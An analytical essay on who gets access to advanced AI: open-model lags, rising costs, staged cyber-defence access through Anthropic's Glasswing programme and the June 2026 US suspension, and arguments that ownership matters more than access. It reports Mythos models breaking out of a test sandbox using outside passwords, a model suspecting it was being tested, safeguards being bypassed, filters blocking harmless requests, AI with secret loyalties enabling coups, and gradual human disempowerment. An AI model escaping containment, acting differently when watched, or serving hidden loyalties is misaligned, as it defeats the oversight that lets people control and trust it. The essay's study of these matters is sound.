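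Mozilla has tried to measure both quantities for AI using METR's tests, which rate a model by how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla estimates that the task length closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months and that open models trail by 4.4 months. The formula then gives a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, so when the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open one can do a task of about seven hours. If the lag grew to nine months and the doubling time stayed the same, the factor would be about 3.1.

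Mozilla also estimates that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That estimate seems optimistic given the evidence from private tests. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Thresholds and contests

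How much the remaining gap matters depends on what people use AI for. Someone with a rash needs a correct diagnosis. Once a free model can give one, a better model adds nothing for that patient, so the gap ends after *L* months no matter how far ahead the best models have moved. Shortening that delay is clearly good, because fewer people go without a correct diagnosis. But medicine has many such thresholds, and the free model may recognise a common rash this year and a rare cancer only much later.

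Many ordinary work tasks probably have a threshold too. RedMonk takes the leading closed models of November 2025 as a rough standard for "good enough" and judges that open models reached it between April and July 2026. A programmer who commented on the LessWrong analysis has access to a top closed model but sometimes chooses a small open one. It does much of the boring work, and he still understands his own code because he has to supervise the model closely.

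In competitive uses the gap never ends this way. A trader profits from spotting a mispriced share before others do, so one whose model spots it a day later may gain nothing. In a lawsuit, a tenant's AI might find every argument that would have won last year, but the landlord's newer model may already have an answer to each. The ratio matters throughout in these uses. If it stays at four, the late user may keep losing even though their tools improve every year. But a constant ratio also means the disadvantage isn't growing, which is milder than the compounding lead that Sharp and colleagues fear.

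Cyber defence is the hardest case, because a shorter delay helps attackers as well as defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found them four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months in 2025. The open models were also far cheaper. On tasks that both solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents.

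A hospital with a small budget could benefit a great deal from that price. But AISI also treats the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A shorter lag gives defenders less time. The hospital gains on balance only if it or its software supplier can use the cheap model to find and fix flaws at least as quickly as criminals can exploit them.

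The most capable model isn't always the most useful one for defenders. When attackers targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it tried to use closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. @IT reports that the company then defended itself with an open Chinese model. The best open models may still be well behind the best closed ones, however. Aspen Digital reports that a joint British and American test found the open model Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest closed models.

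### The rising price of the best AI

The main economic objection to Kurzweil is that the best AI is getting more expensive to use even though each token gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models are often larger and produce far more text while they reason. If the price of each token falls tenfold but a small improvement in the score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best result costs ten times as much. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best models may become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets.

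People with a fixed budget could then wait longer each year for the newest model to become affordable. Suppose the best model costs $100 for a job today, and that each year the price of any level of ability falls tenfold while the cost of using the newest model triples. Someone who can spend $10 on the job will wait a year for today's best model. Next year's best will cost $300 at release, and its price will take almost 18 months to fall to $10. In this example every existing model gets cheaper quickly, but the delay grows by nearly six months a year, the opposite of what Kurzweil predicted.

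That outcome is far from certain. The estimate of rising costs comes from only five to seven record-setting models on each test, and companies can't keep tripling what they charge unless customers are willing to pay. Prices have also fallen fastest for the most capable models, which would shorten the wait for them to become affordable.

James O'Malley, a British writer, pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and regularly uses up his allowance, after which it stops answering him for hours or even days. The next plan would give him five times as much for $100 a month, but he writes in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (O'Malley, 2026) that he can't really justify that alongside his mortgage and other bills. He finds the limits only annoying, but he expects similar ones to become a serious injustice if poorer people come to need AI agents to manage money or claim benefits.

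*Artificial Intelligence for the few* compares subscription prices with incomes around the world. It uses a United Nations target for broadband, which counts a service as affordable if it costs no more than 2 per cent of a country's average income. A $20-a-month plan costs $240 a year, so it is affordable only where average income is at least $12,000. The analysis finds that only a handful of rich countries meet that standard. No country has the average income of $120,000 needed for the $200 plan. In Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti, a year of that plan costs more than the average person earns in a year. Within the United States, the richest fifth of earners can afford the $200 plan by this measure, while the poorest tenth can't afford even the $20 one.

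This method makes access look scarcer than it is, because it counts people who use the free version or a cheap open model as having no access. A 2 per cent limit also makes less sense for a tool that people use to earn a living. And the plans keep changing, so an ability that costs $200 a month now may be free in a year or two. The figures are better evidence of who can afford the newest models today than of who will ever have access to the same abilities.

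Large companies have to ration their use as well. Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, and a division of Microsoft cancelled most of its licences for one such tool after using up a year's AI budget in months, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). Much of this spending comes from people giving agents more work, so rising bills don't prove that the same work has become more expensive. Stripe, a payments company, cut its AI running costs by 73 per cent by using open models on its own systems. Even with Uber's limit, an engineer there can spend up to 75 times as much a month on one tool as O'Malley spends on his subscription.

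Falling prices don't close the gap in how much intelligence people can buy. A writer for VentureBeat asked Kurzweil what would happen if people could rent extra intelligence as companies rent computers, so that a billionaire could buy vastly more of it than anyone else. Kurzweil again mentioned a girl in Africa with a cheap smartphone and said that everyone would have access. But if the price halves, the billionaire and the girl can each buy twice as much, and the ratio between them is unchanged. The billionaire's extra intelligence may matter little if both want a school textbook explained, but it could decide who gets a piece of land they are both bidding for.

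## The case for giving vetted users access first, and how it went in 2026

Cheap AI reaches criminals as well as hospitals, so some gaps in access may protect people. If a programmer and a thief both get access on the same day to a model that finds software flaws, the thief has the easier job, because he needs only one flaw he can exploit. The programmer has to find as many as possible, repair them without breaking anything else, and wait for customers to install the repairs. Supporters of staged access therefore want the programmer to get the model first.

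In cybersecurity this strategy is called differential access. The researchers who coined the term in 2025 wrote about it again in Lawfare after AI companies had begun to try the strategy. The aim is to shift the balance between attack and defence towards defence, so a developer has to get a model to defenders who can use it as well as keep it from criminals. Refusing everyone access would leave defenders unprepared for an attacker who steals a similar model or builds one.

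A developer can restrict access more tightly for more dangerous models. It can give a fairly harmless model to everybody and encourage defenders to adopt it. With a riskier model, it can sort users into tiers: the maker of an operating system gets nearly the full model, a small security firm gets a partly restricted one, and everyone else gets a version that refuses dangerous requests. A model that would give a small gang the abilities of a well-funded intelligence service might go to only a handful of users. Whoever runs it could still test other organisations' defences for them and report what needs fixing.

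The best first users are organisations that can handle the tool safely and that many others rely on. The maker of an operating system meets both tests. A school or a water company is a tempting target for attackers, but it may have no staff who could run the model, and it would probably gain more if its software supplier had access than if it had access itself. Awkwardly, this means the organisations with the most money and staff usually get access first.

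In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument for restriction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He was asking whether AI developers should publish their research and code, not who should use a finished product, but part of his reasoning carries over. If a technology makes it easy to cause a catastrophe and very hard to prevent one, then the more independent groups have it, the more likely it is that at least one will eventually use it, whether by accident, for blackmail or in a war.

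The danger of a leak could grow quickly as more organisations get access. Suppose each one independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an attacker in, for instance through a stolen password. The annual chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is then 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 5 per cent for 50 organisations and 18 per cent for 200, and with 10,000 a leak is practically certain. Vetting can keep a model out of the wrong hands only while the group is small. A developer who wants to reach more people has to make each leak less damaging, by watching how people use the model and cutting off anyone who misuses it.

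Restricting access also has drawbacks, as Bostrom acknowledged. It makes a small group more likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it prevents outsiders from pointing out dangers that the developer has missed. He suspected that safety would suffer particularly, because developers get much more objective feedback on whether their system is capable than on whether it is safe. He favoured partial openness, in which outsiders could help with safety and oversee a project's plans without seeing everything. He also noted that a developer who starts out open but can close at any time hasn't committed to sharing. With staged access, a developer may promise to open up later and then find reasons not to.

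### How long the head start has to be

Early access fully protects people only if the repairs reach them before attackers get a comparable model. If defenders have a head start of *H* months and take *F* months to find and fix a flaw, and a person takes another *I* months to install the repair, that person remains exposed for *F* + *I* − *H* months, or not at all if that number is zero or less.

Suppose the head start is 6 months and defenders need 2 months to find and fix a flaw. A user who installs the repair within the next 4 months is safe. The slowest users take 9 months, so they are exposed for 5 months, from the end of the head start until month 11. The developer could protect them by extending the head start to 11 months, but persuading them to install the repair within 4 months would also protect them.

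Stricter limits on access lengthen *H*, but they may also lengthen *F*, because fewer people are looking for flaws and writing repairs. If a stricter policy gave defenders 2 more months but delayed their repairs by 3, the slowest users would be exposed for a month longer. The formula also leaves out any flaws that defenders miss.

### Choosing the first partners

Anthropic put the idea into practice in April 2026, when its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. The model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at this work and had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic didn't plan to release the model to the public.

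Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

Such a list fits the theory, since a repair to Windows or Linux also protects people who have never heard of Mythos. But it left gaps: according to *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by the policy research group IAPS, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appeared less involved than the big technology companies. IAPS also pointed out that AI developers choose their partners without governments' classified information about threats.

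OpenAI tried a broader approach, giving vetted companies and independent security professionals different levels of access to a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. The researchers who proposed differential access argued in Lawfare that neither company had a concrete plan for turning model access into better defences at the organisations that need them most.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which partly answered the complaint about infrastructure. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

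The 100 million figure wasn't a strict cut-off, but choosing by scale favours large countries and large suppliers. A hospital network that serves all four million people in a small country would rank low, although an attack on it might be just as bad for each patient. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which about 200 organisations had at that point.

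People outside the programme had reason to worry about Mythos even if they didn't want to use it. The Indian Express' *Why, after warning over Mythos risk, Anthropic has launched a version* reports that policymakers in India and elsewhere saw it as a threat to infrastructure such as energy and banking. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos solved 73 per cent of expert-level security challenges. A government without access can't use the model to check its own banks, so it has to trust that a company in another country has chosen the right partners and that those partners will share their fixes.

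### What the partners found

By 22 May, Anthropic and the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to a progress update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with a weaker model. Anthropic sensibly withheld most of the details so that attackers couldn't use them, but this means outsiders can't check the total.

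In Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of them and found that 91 per cent were genuine and 62 per cent really were that serious. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

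The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives a lower repair rate (97 of 1,596 reported flaws), apparently because it counts flaws of every severity. Its claim that defenders had fixed less than 1 per cent of everything the programme discovered is misleading, because it compares repairs to open-source code with a total that includes flaws in the partners' own products. Mozilla alone had fixed more than 97 of those flaws.

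Still, finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, report it to the maintainers and design a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. If that average leaves out unfixed flaws, the true delay is longer, because the hardest ones are probably still unfixed.

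These figures give a rough test of whether the head start is long enough. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Suppose it takes three months to find, confirm and report a flaw, and two more weeks to fix it. A user who then takes nine months to install the fix would still be exposed for six and a half months after other companies caught up if that happened in 6 months, and for two weeks if it took 12. The 12-month estimate looks optimistic, because Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for open models on cyber tasks.

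Slow users are also at risk once a flaw becomes public. By convention, people who find a flaw disclose it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair if one comes out within those 90 days. In the earlier example, the repair is ready after 2 months, so the flaw becomes public after about three and a half. The slowest users install the repair in month 11, so they spend seven and a half months with a flaw that anyone can read about. For the first two and a half of those months, attackers don't have the model and need more skill to exploit the flaw. But some have that skill, so the simple calculation of five months underestimates the exposure.

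Companies also used a generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks through a code-scanning product called Claude Security. They worked quickly largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic gave no breakdown by severity, so the 2,100 can't be compared directly with the 75. Still, the contrast suggests that a weaker model can do a lot of good when the people using it can also make the repairs.

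These numbers don't measure how many attacks the head start prevented, because attackers might never have targeted the flaws that partners repaired. The update's only example of averted harm is a bank that used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, and an ordinary model or a bank employee might have stopped it too. A better test would compare break-ins at partner organisations with break-ins at similar organisations outside the programme, starting when attackers get comparable models. But partners' repairs also protect outsiders who use the same software, so even a very successful programme might produce hardly any difference between the two groups.

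### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a few Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. If someone asked Fable for risky help with cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic chose cautious safeguards, so they also blocked some harmless requests.

Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both versions that day. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models weren't affected.

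Anthropic later gave its account of the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including an open Chinese one, and reported that they could identify the same flaws. If that is right, other models still offered attackers nearly everything the order denied them.

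Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government's letter didn't explain its security concern in detail. The two sides were also in a wider dispute. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Outsiders could hardly tell how much of the order was about security and how much was about that dispute.

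More than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Some of the signatories had a stake in the outcome, since Google was a Glasswing partner. The harm to partners may have been modest, because the order didn't cover older models, and those who still had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it.

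Nationality is also a crude test of who can be trusted with a dangerous tool. The order would have shut out a Canadian who repairs hospital software in Boston but not an American criminal with an ordinary Fable subscription. A government might still prefer this test in an emergency because it doesn't require investigating anyone, but in practice Anthropic couldn't apply it.

On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which referred to "certain trusted partners". The next day it was still unclear which companies would qualify, according to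 Fatimah's report for the German broadcaster DW, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026).

Anthropic had chosen its partners mainly by how many people relied on their software, but partners also had to be American to be included in this partial return. A foreign power company could have met Anthropic's criterion on 2 June and still been waiting for access at the end of the month. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other partners in the US and abroad. Fable returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

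The government could do all this quickly because Anthropic runs its models on computers that it controls or rents, so one letter to one company was enough. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way once people have downloaded it. People who fear misuse may therefore prefer models that a company can switch off, but a hospital abroad that relies on such a model for its defences has good reason to keep a second supplier.

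The dispute also led Anthropic to promise designated officials expanded early access to its most advanced models so that they could test them before a broad release. During the ban, the company had said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear legal process based on technical facts. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). By the summer, staged access was partly government policy, though companies still ran it.

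The settlement slightly inconvenienced ordinary users. Anthropic trained a new filter that, in over 99 per cent of cases, blocked the technique Amazon had found, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during everyday programming. Developers who rely on safeguards to open a model to the public regularly face this trade-off.

### From a short list to tiers

In October Anthropic replaced the short list of partners with three levels of access that security professionals could apply for. The original Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access. The change made the programme more open, at least in principle, because organisations no longer had to wait for Anthropic to select them.

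The November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are still split into a public version and one for vetted users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, which would mean the company has got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

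The division between vetted and unvetted users is less strict than it sounds, because companies with an enterprise subscription can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without going through the verification programme. They can scan their code and track repairs, but they don't get the unrestricted model. That may be enough for a large hospital, but a clinic or volunteer project that can't afford the subscription is still left out unless it gets in through another scheme.

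Vetted users get a model that is better at finding software flaws. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 previously published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3 per cent, a difference of about 150 flaws. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Both models' scores on the published flaws may be inflated, since descriptions of those flaws could have been in their training data.

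Each new model also restarts the race between defenders fixing flaws and attackers exploiting them. Mozilla spent much of 2026 checking Firefox with one Claude model after another, and each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures, according to Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders would need a new head start with each major advance, and they would have to finish installing one set of repairs before the next arrived.

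Vetting users does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible to complete without breaking out. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tests, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The model that trusted partners received in June was much more likely to break out than the one available in November. That is arguably another reason to start with a few expert users, who might notice such behaviour and limit the damage. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected it was being tested more often than most earlier Claude models did, so its better score may not carry over fully to ordinary use.

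### What early users gain

Early access gives security firms a commercial advantage as well as improving safety. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. For decades security firms competed mainly on their staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on which models they can use. If two firms bid to protect a chain of hospitals and only one has Mythos, that firm can promise to find bugs the other would miss. The hospitals may well be right to choose it, but the other firm will then find it harder to grow large enough to qualify for the next model.

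Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, warns in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limits on access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. *The dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even if AI improves defence faster than attack, small organisations, local governments and individuals may lack the tools or expertise to benefit. Security firms without access have a commercial reason to complain about restrictions, though their complaint could still be right.

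Glasswing's budget gives some idea of who benefited first. It provided $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source groups, and the named partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Partners could use their credits to scan open-source code, and a repair to shared software helps everyone who installs it, so the benefits were less lopsided than these figures suggest. But the maintainers lacked time to make repairs, and more free use of the model would mostly have sent them more reports.

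Knowing about a new capability early can be valuable even without using it. Bostrom pointed out that someone who has exclusive knowledge of an idea, even briefly, can profit by trading on it, for example when they are the first to know that an important technology has become feasible. Many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it, so they knew more than other investors about what AI could do to the software industry. A partner that found a serious flaw in another company's product would also have known something that company's shareholders didn't.

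Confidentiality rules and limits on trading could reduce that risk, much as they do for lawyers who work on a merger. The competitive advantage is harder to remove, because giving some defenders access first puts them ahead of others. It is easier to justify when the early users fix software that others depend on, and when their exclusive access ends once attackers can get a comparable model, since after that the restriction mainly keeps out other defenders. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria for access and hear appeals from organisations it turned down. It could also decide, before the first users get the model, what conditions would end the restriction.

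## The case that ownership and control matter more than access

A fair rule for deciding who gets a model first would not settle who owns it. Suppose an accountant and her employer both get the best AI model on the same day, at a price both can afford. At first it helps her work faster. A year later, a new version can do her whole job, and her employer lays her off. They had equal access throughout, but he owns the business, so he keeps the money that used to be her salary. She would struggle to sell her services elsewhere because her potential customers have the model too.

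People who think ownership matters more than access expect that as AI replaces human labour, companies and governments will depend less on ordinary people, and most workers will lose the power to bargain or refuse.

### Why states invest in people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the economic argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power, for instance by voting or rebelling. A government funded by taxes collects more when its citizens are productive, so it pays for schools, roads and courts. Technology companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because rivals wanted to hire the same programmers.

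Some governments, known as rentier states, already get most of their income from a resource such as oil, so they have less to gain from educating their people. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. War and authoritarian rule are a large part of the reason, so this poverty can't be attributed to mineral wealth alone.

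Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. Advanced AI and robots could do that work too. Parents may always want human teachers, as a common reply holds, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages can't pay for them.

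They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. As AI companies provide a larger share of revenue, rich countries would start to resemble oil states. But Norway is one of the best places in the world to live, so a government's sources of revenue don't determine how it treats people.

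### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without anyone planning it, because each company and government does what suits it at the time. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one whose AI makes decisions faster, and a government that relies on human soldiers may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

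People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need their work, and Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this because we have never had to live without it. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. An automated force wouldn't refuse, and with enough surveillance it might stop the crowd from gathering. Elections could continue, but they would mean less if AI systems wrote and interpreted laws that voters couldn't follow.

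For a long time this could look like prosperity, with people growing richer every year while making fewer of the decisions that matter. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people in a very rich economy struggle to afford food.

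The obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would make citizens depend on the state just when the state stopped depending on their taxes. If the government cut the payments, people would have little to withhold in return.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. That does seem to be a weakness. The people hurt by automation early on would be angry while they could still vote and strike, and they might halt it before they lost that power. The transition would then be rough because ordinary people still had power.

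### Coups with few accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster and more deliberate route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize control of a country today needs many people to cooperate. AI soldiers and officials that obeyed one leader would remove that need. A developer might also build AI with a secret loyalty, and an army could then adopt that AI without noticing the loyalty. Or a few people in a company or government might have sole use of systems that far surpass everyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

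If only one person or group can use a system, access is extremely unequal, so the two views partly agree here. But ordinary access would do little to reduce the other two dangers. Giving every citizen an excellent chatbot, for example, doesn't make a country much safer if one man controls all the army's drones.

### Frozen wealth

Equal access could even help make inequality permanent. *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, a No Set Gauge blog essay that became a chapter of The Intelligence Curse, warns that today's power structures could become fixed. Scott Alexander sets out the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. At present, a person without money can get rich by working or starting a company. Once AI does both better than any human, only people who already have wealth can increase it. If everyone also has an equally good AI investment adviser,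 everyone earns the same return.

Suppose one family has $1 million and another has $10,000, and both reinvest everything at 30 per cent a year. After ten years each has about 13.8 times what it started with, which is $13.8 million for the first and $138,000 for the second. Both are much richer, but the first family still has a hundred times as much as the second. A family that started with nothing still has nothing. In practice the poorer family would probably have to spend some of its returns, so the ratio would grow.

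In the essay's best-case scenario, society resembles a richer and more unequal Norway. Everyone lives well, but people are important only because of something they or a relative did before AGI, such as working at OpenAI.

Alexander doubts this, partly because he thinks governments are fairly likely to step in. Voters who reject wealth taxes today may feel differently about taxing immortal, unemployed billionaires. A tax that kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate would slowly shrink old fortunes relative to the economy. If the return after tax were 3 per cent and the economy grew by 5 per cent, a fortune's relative size would halve in about 36 years.

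He also points out that people could save part of a basic income. In his example, returns are so high that money multiplies a thousandfold in a year, so someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later. The largest wealth gap might eventually be between people who started saving early and people born centuries later.

There is another reason to doubt that owners will keep their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong position at the start. If great landowners couldn't keep their power through a period of rapid growth, a modest holding of shares may not protect an ordinary family either.

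### Why some of these authors still want wide access

Drago and Laine want AI to spread widely, including through open-weight models. They worry about a period when a system that can do a skilled job costs, say, $20,000 a year. A company would save most of a salary by buying one, while few individuals could afford their own. Competition from open models would help keep that period short.

Drago and Laine also see wide access as a check on whoever controls the best systems. In the closing part of their series, they reject proposals to put advanced AI under a single national project or a global authority. They fear that such power would outlast the emergency that justified it, as it did in the Soviet Union, where Marxist theory had promised that the state would wither away. They would rather make AI's dangers easier to survive, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting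 insecure software, so that governments have less reason to restrict it. Bostrom argued for restriction on the grounds that each additional holder of a dangerous technology adds to the risk. Drago and Laine reply that it would be harder for an AI to seize power in a world full of other capable systems, unless it could improve itself extremely quickly.

For Drago and Laine, however, access is mostly a way to gain time. People who can work productively alongside AI stay useful for longer, and can use that time to collect data, build businesses and buy a stake in the new economy. Drago and Laine want people to own their power rather than borrow it. Anthropic's customers saw the difference in June 2026, when they lost access to two models in one day. In the long run, each person might have an AI agent that reflects their judgement and taste and earns money for them, and the state would tax that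 person's income. Drago and Laine also want governments to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no single group has a monopoly. Such sharing is much narrower than public access, but it could be enough for a legislature or court to detect a plot. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to the access view when they propose AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with faster negotiations. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

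### A smaller share of a larger economy

The main economic reply is that workers can receive a smaller share of income without becoming poorer. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by that year, and the economy is growing by 15 per cent a year. They don't say how likely this is.

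In this scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60 per cent to 45.2 per cent, but total output is 32.4 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. Workers therefore earn about the same in total as they would have without AI, since 0.452 × 1.324 is about 0.60. The owners of capital get nearly all of the gain, and their income is 81 per cent higher than it would have been.

The economist Alex Tabarrok had made the same point more generally in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). If AI multiplies output by *m*, workers as a group break even when their share of output falls from 60 per cent to 0.60/*m*. Suppose the economy would have grown by 2 per cent a year without AI. If it grows by 5 per cent instead, *m* is about 1.34 after ten years, so workers break even with a 45 per cent share. If it grows by 10 per cent, they break even with 28 per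 cent.

Slow growth can be worse for workers than a boom. In one of Tabarrok's examples, growth rises only to 2.1 per cent and workers' share falls to 56.6 per cent. Keeping workers as well off as they would have been without AI would require a transfer of 2.7 per cent of GDP. In his most extreme example, workers' share falls to 22.9 per cent while the economy grows by 10 per cent a year. The required transfer is then 5.3 per cent of GDP, but the economy is more than twice the size.

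Part of the compensation could come from changing who pays tax. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) suggests moving taxes from labour to consumption. If workers account for 45 per cent of consumption, each dollar moved saves them a dollar in labour tax and costs them 45 cents in consumption tax, a net gain of 55 cents. Governments may have to make a change like this anyway. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that rich countries rely heavily on taxing labour income, which may shrink just as the need for redistribution is greatest.

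Economists also dispute how far workers' share of income can fall. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains that a third hammer adds little while people have only two hands. As long as machines need workers, adding machines lowers the return on each one and raises wages. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that workers' share would reach zero only under extreme assumptions, such as machines replacing people perfectly in every task. But the ownership view could be right even if the share stayed above zero, because a small group could still gain most of the influence over the future, as Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes.

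### What the total hides

In the extreme scenario, the total stays level because some workers gain roughly what others lose. Cognitive workers, who include managers, professionals and office staff, earn 31 per cent less as a group than they would have without AI. Their wages are 11.5 per cent lower, and nearly 18 per cent of them are unemployed. Wages in other jobs are about a third higher.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that restoring the cognitive workers' income would take about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. They add that no society has made transfers on that scale because of a new technology. Tabarrok finds this too gloomy, since over ten years many accountants will retire and young people can train as nurses instead. The United States spent about 2.5 per cent of GDP on unemployment benefits in 2020, and Britain spent roughly 5 per cent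 of GDP on compensation when it abolished slavery. The British example arguably helps the other side, because it shows that a government can raise large sums for people with political influence, in this case the slaveowners.

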